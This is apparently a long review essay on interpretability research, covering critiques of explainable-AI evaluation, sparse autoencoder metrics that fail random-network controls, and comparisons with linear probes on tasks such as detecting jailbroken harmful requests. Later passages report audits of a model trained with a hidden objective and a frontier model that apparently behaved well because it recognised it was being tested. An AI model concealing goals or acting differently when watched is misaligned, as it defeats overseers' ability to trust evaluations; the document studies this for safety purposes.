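Critics had complained for years about vague goals and missing tests. In 2017 Tim Miller and colleagues found no empirical testing in any of 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people can often tackle the underlying problems, such as discrimination, in other ways. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a 2023 series of posts, Stephen Casper asked researchers to show that their tools help with engineering tasks, such as finding flaws planted in a network. Later that year, in *Against Almost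 Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the ways interpretability was supposed to make AI safer and disputed nearly all of them.

The field acknowledged some of its critics' concerns. Casper co-wrote the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which treats the validation of explanations as an open problem. Barez and colleagues write that it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods are enough to deal with the crucial failures that other methods handle badly. But audits of the literature suggest that many researchers accepted the criticism without changing how they worked.

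Suh, Hurley and colleagues ran the largest audit, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025). They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the database Scopus, then searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", which left 253 papers. After reading these and excluding 16 as off topic, they counted 128 that had tested explanations on people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

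That figure is almost certainly too low. The search terms left out "user study", a very common name for such tests, and would have missed any paper that mentioned its experiment only in the main text. Other audits found more. Suh and colleagues themselves cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, a fifth of which evaluated a method with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of their 617 conference papers. A fair estimate for leading conferences is therefore between a tenth and a fifth, which is still low for a field that promises explanations to people.

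The tests Suh and colleagues found were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many evaluations amounted to asking participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was obviously bad.

Suh and colleagues also checked how many of the 253 papers cited the 2017 warning by Miller and colleagues. Eleven did, and six of those had tested their methods on people, about the same rate as among all the on-topic papers (54%). Eleven papers are too few to prove much, but they give no sign that researchers who cited the warning were more likely to act on it.

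Some interpretability research doesn't need human subjects. A researcher who wants to know how a network adds hours on a clock can test her explanation on the network. Suh and colleagues agree that this is true of scientific work but think such cases are a small minority. They may be underestimating the share, since Moshkovitz and colleagues classed 19% of their papers as mechanistic interpretability. But even that share is too small to explain why the great majority of papers had no user study.

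The field looks healthier judging by its citations. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied interpretability and analysis research in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. They built a network of 185,384 papers, which included papers from two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, the papers those cited, and the papers that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people and read 556 papers closely.

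Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, based on labels from an imperfect classifier. Among survey respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it had given them research ideas and 65% said it had changed how they thought about what models can and cannot do. Many researchers had also built new methods on interpretability findings, but the most influential papers outside the subfield cited those findings without being driven by them. Respondents mostly thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than the others did.

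This is decent evidence that interpretability research has been useful to other researchers. It is much weaker evidence of progress toward DARPA's or Anthropic's goals, because people can cite a paper they find interesting even if it doesn't help an analyst or expose a deceptive model. The survey may also overstate how useful the research has been, since people who care about interpretability were probably more likely to answer.

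Researchers built successful neural networks long before anyone had a good theory of them. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning still had a clear signal of progress, because its predictions kept improving on shared benchmarks, and they see no comparable signal in explainability. This is their answer to the defense that perhaps interpretability researchers should also keep inventing methods and define their goals later. Their answer seems right to us, because people can work without a theory for a long time if they can tell when a method works, but it is much harder without that signal.

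### The stated goals compared

None of the goals below had all three of a measure, a threshold and a date. DARPA's goal came closest, and its managers could say fairly precisely what had failed.

| Stated goal | Measure | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, 2016: users understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems | Yes: users' performance with explanations, against a baseline | None in the text of the call | 2021 |
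| Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017: present models in terms a human can understand | Yes: three levels of test | None | None |
| Olah and colleagues, 2020: reverse-engineer networks into features and circuits | Partial: share of the network explained, but the total is unknown | None | None |
| Sharkey and colleagues, 2025: predict a network's behaviour or achieve other practical goals | Partial: accuracy of predictions, but other successes also count | None | None |
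| Anthropic's goal in Amodei's essay, 2025: "reliably detect most model problems" | Partial: detection rate, but with no list of problems | "Reliably" and "most", without numbers | "By 2027" |
| Amodei's forecast, 2025: a true "MRI for AI" | None named | "Reliable", without a number | 2030 to 2035 |

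## Why did interpretability's own scores keep improving?

Researchers had no agreed measure of how well they understood a network, but from 2023 they had several scores they could compute without human judges. Most of these scores evaluated one tool, the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), and new SAE designs kept improving them. Researchers later tested the scores and found that several stayed high even after they replaced the network or part of the SAE with random numbers. Other scores were too noisy to rank the designs being compared.

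### Why single neurons are hard to read

Studying a network's neurons, the units that each produce one activation, often fails to explain the network because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, describes a neuron in an image network that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in the small language model the paper studies responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

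The *superposition hypothesis* is one explanation. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If each feature has its own direction, which is a pattern across many neurons, the layer can represent far more features than it has neurons. The features interfere slightly with one another, but this does little harm while only a few are active at once. That is plausible for language, because a topic such as DNA comes up in few sentences, and two unrelated topics rarely come up together.

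### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is meant to undo the superposition. It turns a list of activations, x, into a longer list, z, with one number for each item in a dictionary, and then tries to rebuild x from z. The half that produces z is the *encoder*:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a table of learned numbers, b_enc is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The *decoder* does the rebuilding:

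x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one dictionary item. The decoder multiplies each direction by that item's entry in z and adds the results. Researchers usually call the items "features" too, but an item may not match a feature of the network.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following *loss* as small as possible, on average, over a very large number of activations:

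loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the sum of the entries in z multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses, penalises the SAE for using many items.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the dictionary has three items, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activations (3, 4) perfectly as 3A + 4B, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5C, with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours using C alone. Researchers hope that the item with the lower penalty is also one the network uses, but the loss doesn't measure that or whether a person could understand the item.

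Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion data points from a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 items, and some items had clear meanings, such as DNA sequences or legal language.

### How researchers scored new designs

In most of machine learning, researchers can tell whether a method works from its error on new data. Bricken and colleagues looked for a similar metric to guide their work but reported that they "have yet to find anything satisfactory", and researchers in the field went ahead with the metrics they had.

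One was *explained variance*, which compares the SAE's error with the error of always guessing the average activation:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean‖²)

A score of 0 means the SAE does no better than that guess, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. An SAE can usually raise its score by using more items at once, so researchers compare designs at the same sparsity, measured as *L0*, the average number of active items. They plot reconstruction against L0 for each design and favor the design with the better curve.

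Several designs competed in this way. TopK keeps only the k largest entries of z for each input, while BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more items than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each item, and Matryoshka trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. In an online comment, Rajamanoharan, who helped design another type called the Gated SAE, used these curves to judge a variation on it.

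The other common number was an automated score for how well people could understand the items. Language models do the scoring because nobody can read 100,000 items by hand. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical version in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For each of 200 items, they gave a language model up to 15 passages that activated the item strongly and asked for a short description. A second copy of the model was given only the description and 100 new passages, and had to identify the half that activated the item. The score is the share of passages it classified correctly, so guessing would score about 0.5.

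### Why a lower error says little about use

SAEs have never rebuilt activations perfectly. Adrià Garriga-Alonso puts the usual explained variance at about 80% in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. A rise from 75% to 80% is real progress at reconstruction, but SAEs are trained to reconstruct, so bigger dictionaries and better training methods can raise explained variance whether or not the dictionary entries mean anything.

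A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score well and still miss a feature that someone needs. Suppose twenty equally strong features are active at any moment, and a feature for deceiving the user is just as strong but active on only one word in 10,000. That feature accounts for about 0.0005% of the variance, so an SAE could miss it completely with no visible effect on the share of variance it explains.

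A good reconstruction also doesn't show that a dictionary is the only right one. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their dictionary items. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports an extreme case in SAEs trained with limited computing power. Their reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while their dictionaries' similarity to each other was still within 1.5% of the similarity between random dictionaries.

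Researchers also put the rebuilt activations back into the language model and measured how much worse it predicted text. They often reported this as "loss recovered", which compares the increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. For example, if the model's prediction loss is 3.0 normally, 12.0 with zeros and 3.3 with the SAE, the SAE recovers 97% of the loss. This score looks nearly perfect because setting the activations to zero damages the model so much. Lucius Bushnaq proposed measuring instead how small an ordinary model would have to be to predict text equally badly. By this measure, the best result he knew of, from OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million items, kept about a tenth of the original model's performance. Arthur Conmy, another designer of the Gated SAE, said his team had kept the older measure mostly "for continuity's sake" with Anthropic's work,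 and that the updated paper would also give the raw losses.

Garriga-Alonso points to a partial remedy. Researchers tracing a computation can add an "error node", which holds whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. If the error node matters to the computation, the SAE has missed something relevant. This makes an imperfect SAE safer to use, but it doesn't make explained variance a better guide for choosing an SAE.

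### Random networks with good scores

The null control came to interpretability from work on *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' learned numbers with random ones and redrew the maps. A random network can't recognise anything, so a map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal. Some popular methods produced nearly the same maps as before, because they mostly traced edges in the image. Those maps had looked convincing because people would expect a bird detector to use a bird's outline.

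In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to SAEs. A *transformer* is the type of network behind today's language models. They took models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion learned numbers, and made randomised copies, some of which kept the trained model's table of word representations. They trained SAEs on the original and each copy. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so a repeated word gave a different input each time.

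In many settings, the SAEs for trained and randomised models had similar automated scores and reconstruction. Only the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider for the smallest models than for the largest.

A likely reason is that the activations still carry information about the input words, as they did in the randomised BERT. An SAE can assign an item to one word's pattern, and a language model can easily describe an item that responds to one word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each item's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the items were becoming more abstract, but not in the randomised models. The standard scores did not detect this difference between the SAEs.

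Defenders of SAEs made much the same point in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One participant blamed the evaluation method and was willing to bet that items from random networks would be much worse. Another noted that Anthropic had already tried random weights in 2023. Its researchers found many single-word items, could not make much sense of the rest, and concluded that training had created a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

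Those who replied offer a fair defence of SAEs, but they concede that the automated score was faulty. Anthropic ran its test on a single-layer model, where, as Heap and colleagues note, automated scores did separate trained models from random ones. A score that passes a null control on a tiny model can fail it on a larger one, so researchers need to repeat the control as they scale up.

### Testing against known features

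Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so nobody can count how many of them an SAE has found. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions to serve as the true features and combined about 20 of them to make each list of 100 activations. Then they trained four SAE designs with the right dictionary size and sparsity.

In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Someone choosing a design by explained variance would not have seen this difference.

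TopK did even better when all features were equally common, recovering 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200. TopK's result shows that the task was possible. But the artificial features were active independently of one another, unlike features in real text. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's success depended on this simple setting, because on real activations its scores, like the other designs', were hard to distinguish from those of partly random versions.

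### Freezing parts of the SAE

Those partly random versions were the other half of the study. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 items on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, alongside three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** every item's direction stays at its random starting value. The encoder can still learn when to use each item.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.
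- **Frozen encoder:** the pattern that activates each item stays random. Training sets only the item's threshold and its direction in the decoder.

They compared these with full SAEs on explained variance, the automated description score and two other tests. *Sparse probing* finds the single item that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurately that item does so alone. *Causal editing* swaps some of the items active on "Paris" for those active on "Tokyo". After a perfect edit, the model would place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

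These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active items:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated description, against 0.90 for the full SAE. Some items in the frozen versions had descriptions such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". With tens of thousands of random items, a few will match almost any concept by luck. This is probably why, in sparse probing, the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the full SAE's improvement over guessing.

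The comparison is less damning for SAEs than the numbers in the paper's abstract, where frozen versions scored 0.87 against the full SAE's 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The probing and editing scores come from different frozen versions, and no single version matched the full SAE on everything. Across all the models and layers tested, full SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, though often only slightly.

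The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of reaching 0.8 similarity with a given true feature. But a direction can keep 0.8 similarity with its random start and still reach about 0.6 with a true feature, which is high in 2,304 dimensions. Its good scores may therefore partly reflect real learning. The frozen decoder is the cleaner control for whether directions matter, and it did much worse on causal editing.

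The experiment shows that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE's items are meaningful, since an SAE with random directions or random triggers can score nearly as high as a full one. It doesn't show that the items in a full SAE are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Garriga-Alonso likewise thinks giving up on SAEs would be an overcorrection, although they had not helped in his own research. He regards automated description as the weak part and expects it to improve as language models write more specific descriptions. Better language models would help with vague descriptions, but they would also describe single-word items from a random network more accurately, so researchers would still need the null control.

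### Measures too noisy to pick a winner

Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, by checking whether each score stayed the same when the test was rerun, rose as an SAE trained, and tracked the truth on artificial data. Two measures did badly. One tests whether switching off the items for a concept disrupts that concept and spares related ones. The other tests whether switching off items can remove a false association, such as the assumption that all doctors are men. At some settings, both scores fell during training. On artificial data, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher on the false-association test than a perfect SAE built from the true features.

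Sparse probing was more reliable, and its scores mostly rose with the true quality of the SAE. The most reliable version used 113 datasets instead of the original five. The original version is noisy when it uses a single item. From five reruns on one SAE, Chanin estimated that two single-run scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The gap between the full SAE and the frozen decoder was only 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, so the threshold doesn't apply exactly to their scores, but a better probing test might separate the full SAE from the frozen-decoder version more clearly.

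The audit also examined comparisons between similar designs, the kind SAE designers usually make. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

Noise like this can create apparent progress through the regressional form of Goodhart's law. On one of the worst settings, reruns of the same SAE averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. If a team tested four equally good SAEs once each and reported the best score, that score would average about 0.116 (assuming the errors follow a bell curve), an apparent gain of 23%. Later teams would then build on a design that was no better than the others.

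### A measure that passes the control

Better measures are possible, at least for images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs that people had labelled, for instance with the colours and patterns of birds. For each label, they found up to three SAE items that together were active on the photographs with that label. They then used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as whether a bird's breast was plain or spotted, and checked whether the matching items switched on or off accordingly.

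The matching and editing scores were both clearly lower for an untrained SAE and for random activations, with the editing score nearly zero. Three older measures failed this control on at least one of the two image collections, and one gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. Klotz and colleagues also found that untrained SAEs matched more labels as their dictionaries grew, because a larger dictionary has more items that could match. They therefore subtracted the untrained score when comparing dictionary sizes, which other researchers could easily copy.

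Even these two measures sometimes gave conflicting results. On the bird photographs, TopK dictionaries matched the labels better as they grew to 2,048 items, but their response to edited pictures peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. A designer who followed only the matching score would have chosen too large a dictionary.

The method requires people to label the concepts in advance. It can show that an SAE finds spotted breasts, but not that the SAE would find a fault nobody had thought to list. Finding such faults is much of what people want from interpretability.

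### Do interpretable items work better?

A score could also be useful if it predicted how well an SAE works in practice. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for steering, in which researchers add an item's direction to a model's activations to push its answers toward a concept. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. They compared each SAE's automated description score with its steering score, for which a language model judged whether the answers expressed the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

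The rank correlation between an SAE's description score and how well it steered was 0.298. In a random pair of SAEs, the one with the better description score also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The link was clearest among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among those with many active features.

Wang and colleagues then kept only the items that changed the model's next-word predictions most, which roughly doubled the steering scores. The correlation between the description and steering scores fell to 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Part of this fall may have come from scoring different sets of items, because the description score still covered a broad sample of each SAE's items while the steering score covered only the selected few. But someone steering a model would use the selected items, and the description score was almost no help in choosing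 an SAE for that purpose.

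## What did tests on outside tasks show?

If a good description score doesn't help researchers choose an SAE for steering, they can instead test SAEs on tasks that people outside the field want done. Several teams did this between late 2024 and spring 2025, and SAEs mostly did worse than simpler methods. Two of those methods, linear probes and steering vectors, appear in nearly all the comparisons.

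### Linear probes and steering vectors

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects examples with and without the property, such as harmful and harmless requests, runs the model on them and records the activations x at some layer. Training then finds a weight for each activation, w, and an offset, b, that make this probability high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones:

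P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The term w·x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and training produced w = (2, −1) and b = −3. For a request with activations (3, 1), w·x + b = 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88.

A *steering vector* is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from a model's activations to change its behaviour. An easy way to get one is to average the activations for each of two groups of examples and take the difference. If harmful requests average (4, 1) and harmless ones (2, 2), the difference is (2, −1). Subtracting it from an activation of (3, 1) leaves (1, 2), which the probe rates as only 5% likely to be harmful. The later layers use the changed activations, so the model may respond as if the request were harmless.

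Both methods usually need labelled examples of their target. An SAE learns from unlabelled text, and a researcher then searches its features for a useful one. Researchers can compare SAEs directly with both methods because the encoder detects the chosen feature and the feature's decoder direction can steer the model.

Most of the detection results below use AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example with the property being detected above a random example without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

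### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on a task they had chosen partly because they thought SAEs might have an advantage. The task was to recognise prompts in which a user wants help to cause harm, including those in which the user disguises the request with a jailbreak.

The researchers trained their classifiers on 4,046 examples, using the activations of a chat version of Google's Gemma 2 model. The harmful requests came from one public collection and the harmless ones from another. The researchers used four jailbreaks to make harmful requests look innocent, and made innocent requests look harmful, for instance by asking how many words a nasty text contained. The final test used 3,850 examples from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making innocent requests look harmful. Testing on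 such *out of distribution* examples, which differ in kind from the training data, matters because real attackers will invent new tricks.

A linear probe on all the activations scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 out of distribution. No probe on a single SAE item could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 items fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse than the linear probe out of distribution. The team suspected that its SAEs had seen too little conversation, so it trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

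Another experiment suggests one reason. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. With the original SAEs, this lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of example but by 0.048 out of distribution. The reconstruction had evidently lost some of the information that helped the probe classify new kinds of example.

Smith and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better out of distribution. An ordinary probe can use every activation, so it can easily fit accidental differences between two collections of text. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE would have an item for each. A probe limited to a few SAE items should then rely on those concepts rather than on accidental differences.

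They later doubted this argument and were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should win. An SAE may also have items for the accidental differences, and harmful intent may not be a simple combination of anything. The failure is therefore hard to interpret, because it could be due to badly trained SAEs, a flaw in the whole approach or just an unsuitable task.

The team called the result "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They decided to pivot because other studies were also finding much the same on different tasks.

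### Gains that vanished against better baselines

The largest of these studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. The researchers expected SAEs to help most where an ordinary probe is hard to train, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, flipped up to half of the training labels, or tested on altered data such as translations.

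With enough SAEs to choose from, one will beat the baseline on the test data by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated someone who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on a separate validation set, and only then runs it on the test data. They did this with five ordinary methods, then again with SAE probes added. When data were plentiful and balanced, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. When data were scarce or imbalanced, adding SAE probes did not improve average performance.

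The researchers compared an SAE probe directly with a standard linear probe in two conditions where validation data are a poor guide: when the labels are wrong and when the test data differ in kind. The linear probe did better on average. One SAE feature shows how an SAE probe can fail. It recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French, where it was not active on the phrase.

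Much of the SAE probes' apparent gain on the baselines came from an uneven comparison. At first, both kinds of probe used only the activations at the last word of each prompt, and SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. The researchers then let the SAE probes use each item's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while the baselines were still limited to the last word, and the SAE probes' win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the researchers gave the baselines a learned way to combine information from the whole prompt.

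An earlier Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for SAEs on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that its baseline was also weak, because the baseline used the highest value of each raw activation across the prompt, a method that worked poorly in their own tests. They did not have the dataset, so they could not check.

They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Over the same period, SAE designers kept reporting better reconstruction.

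### Steering and unlearning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. Its concepts came from the automatic descriptions of SAE items, 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma models, and a language model wrote examples with and without each concept. For steering, another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

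| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE item, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE item, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting here means asking a model in words to include a concept or to judge whether a text contains it. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one direction to both detect a concept and steer the model.

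SAEs did badly at detection mainly because their descriptions pointed to the wrong items. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the item instead, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which is still no better than counting words, a method that needs no access to the model's activations. The high score for word counts suggests that the detection task was fairly easy, partly because text written by a language model has telltale vocabulary.

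In steering, SAEs did better than linear probes but far worse than prompting. Using labelled examples to choose SAE features didn't help, so a feature that is good at detecting a concept may be poor at producing it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. They matched SAE items to tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best-matching pairs and chose a steering strength for each. On several forums, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. This is good evidence that poor descriptions had lowered SAEs' scores, but weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA, because LoRA's score came from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new tags than on the old descriptions, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with SAE items as "controlled damage"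 to the model and recommend it more for research than for products.

*Unlearning* means removing some of a model's knowledge, for instance about biological weapons, without harming the rest. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this with SAE items related to biology in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions and kept only those a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, to exclude lucky guesses. This left 172 questions for one small model.

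Setting an item to zero had no effect, but forcing it to a large negative value did. In the main comparison, the SAE method could remove about as much knowledge as an existing fine-tuning method called RMU. It did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but seemed to do less damage to the prediction of ordinary web text. After RMU, one model answered "A" to 62% of the questions, compared with 25% before, so it may partly have learned to answer badly instead of forgetting. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAE unlearning would not succeed without a large change to the SAEs or to the method. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) continue this work.

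### The decision to deprioritise SAEs

Smith and colleagues thought no single failure meant much, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs. The small number of successes worried them more. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a task where SAEs clearly beat the baselines. They knew of a few, such as preventing a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) in its code, but considered these somewhat niche or contrived. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also just found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

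These failures were not fully independent. All four studies used SAEs from the Google DeepMind team's Gemma Scope collection, so a defect in that collection could have affected every result. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on a Llama model with SAEs from another group, which makes this explanation less likely. The studies also had some authors in common, with Nanda and Rajamanoharan working on both probing studies and Conmy on the harmful-intent and unlearning studies. But these researchers had helped develop SAEs and had reasons to want them to succeed, which makes their negative results more credible.

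The team decided to deprioritise basic SAE research "for the moment" and look into other topics, such as comparing models before and after training. It speculated that the field had put too much effort into SAEs. It kept them as one tool among several and said it might return to the basic research if someone made progress on their main faults. It advised people still working on SAEs to spend much less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more on finding out what limited SAEs in practice. Nanda's team later drew on this experience to develop a general approach to choosing research.

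### Finding a known variable inside a network

A month later, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from a large group of universities, gave a similar result. It tested whether methods could find where a model stores a particular piece of information. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by carrying a one. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carrying. If a researcher has found the activations that hold the carried digit, copying them from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

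A method that learned its directions from the known variable averaged 88% across layers at locating the answer to multiple-choice science questions inside one of the Gemma models. Selecting from the model's raw activations scored 82%, and selecting from SAE items scored 70%. For a city's continent, the methods scored 75%, 66% and 64%, respectively. No method found the carried digit in arithmetic in that model, which may not use one.

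Only an interpretability researcher would want to locate a carried digit, so this is not an outside task. But the benchmark also shows that some interpretability methods have improved on a measure with a sensible control. Mueller and colleagues compared ways of finding the connections a model relies on for a task, using a score where 0 is perfect. On a sentence-completion task in the small model GPT-2, random selections of connections scored 0.75 and several methods scored 0.03 or lower. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports that methods that do not assume a concept is a straight direction substantially improved the locating of variables.

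### Looking for something unexpected

The Google DeepMind team concluded that SAEs do worse than other methods when researchers know what they are looking for, but can help them notice things they did not expect. This makes sense because researchers who know the target can label examples of it and train a method on them, which they can't do for a problem they haven't thought of.

In an early version of the team's own experiment, one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The harmful requests were all instructions, so only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before running the main test. Without the SAEs, the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on new data.

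Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in well-known datasets. One dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and an SAE item that seemed to detect bad grammar often conflicted with the labels. When they had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from about 25% of the labels. On these sentences the item did much better than a linear probe, which was trained on the faulty labels. In another dataset, text by ChatGPT was more likely than human text to end in a full stop, so a classifier could score well by checking the punctuation.

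Here too, a better baseline reduced the apparent advantage of SAEs. The researchers ran ordinary linear probes over a large body of text, read the highest-scoring passages and found the same punctuation problem. A linear probe also exposed the bad grammar labels. SAEs made the faults easier to spot, partly because public websites already list descriptions of SAE features. SAEs might still have a real advantage when a dataset has several faults, since a probe combines them into one direction while an SAE can list them as separate features.

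*Auditing* is a more demanding test of discovery, in which researchers examine a model for problems that nobody has described to them. The red-team exercise that Amodei described was an audit. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran it in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective, and they did not tell the teams looking for the objective what it was. Some teams found interpretability tools useful, which shows that the tools can help in an audit but not that they are necessary.

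### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic had trouble auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but it often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so it might have behaved well only because it detected the test. To check, researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested. The measured rate then rose to about 8%, according to the Google DeepMind team's later account.

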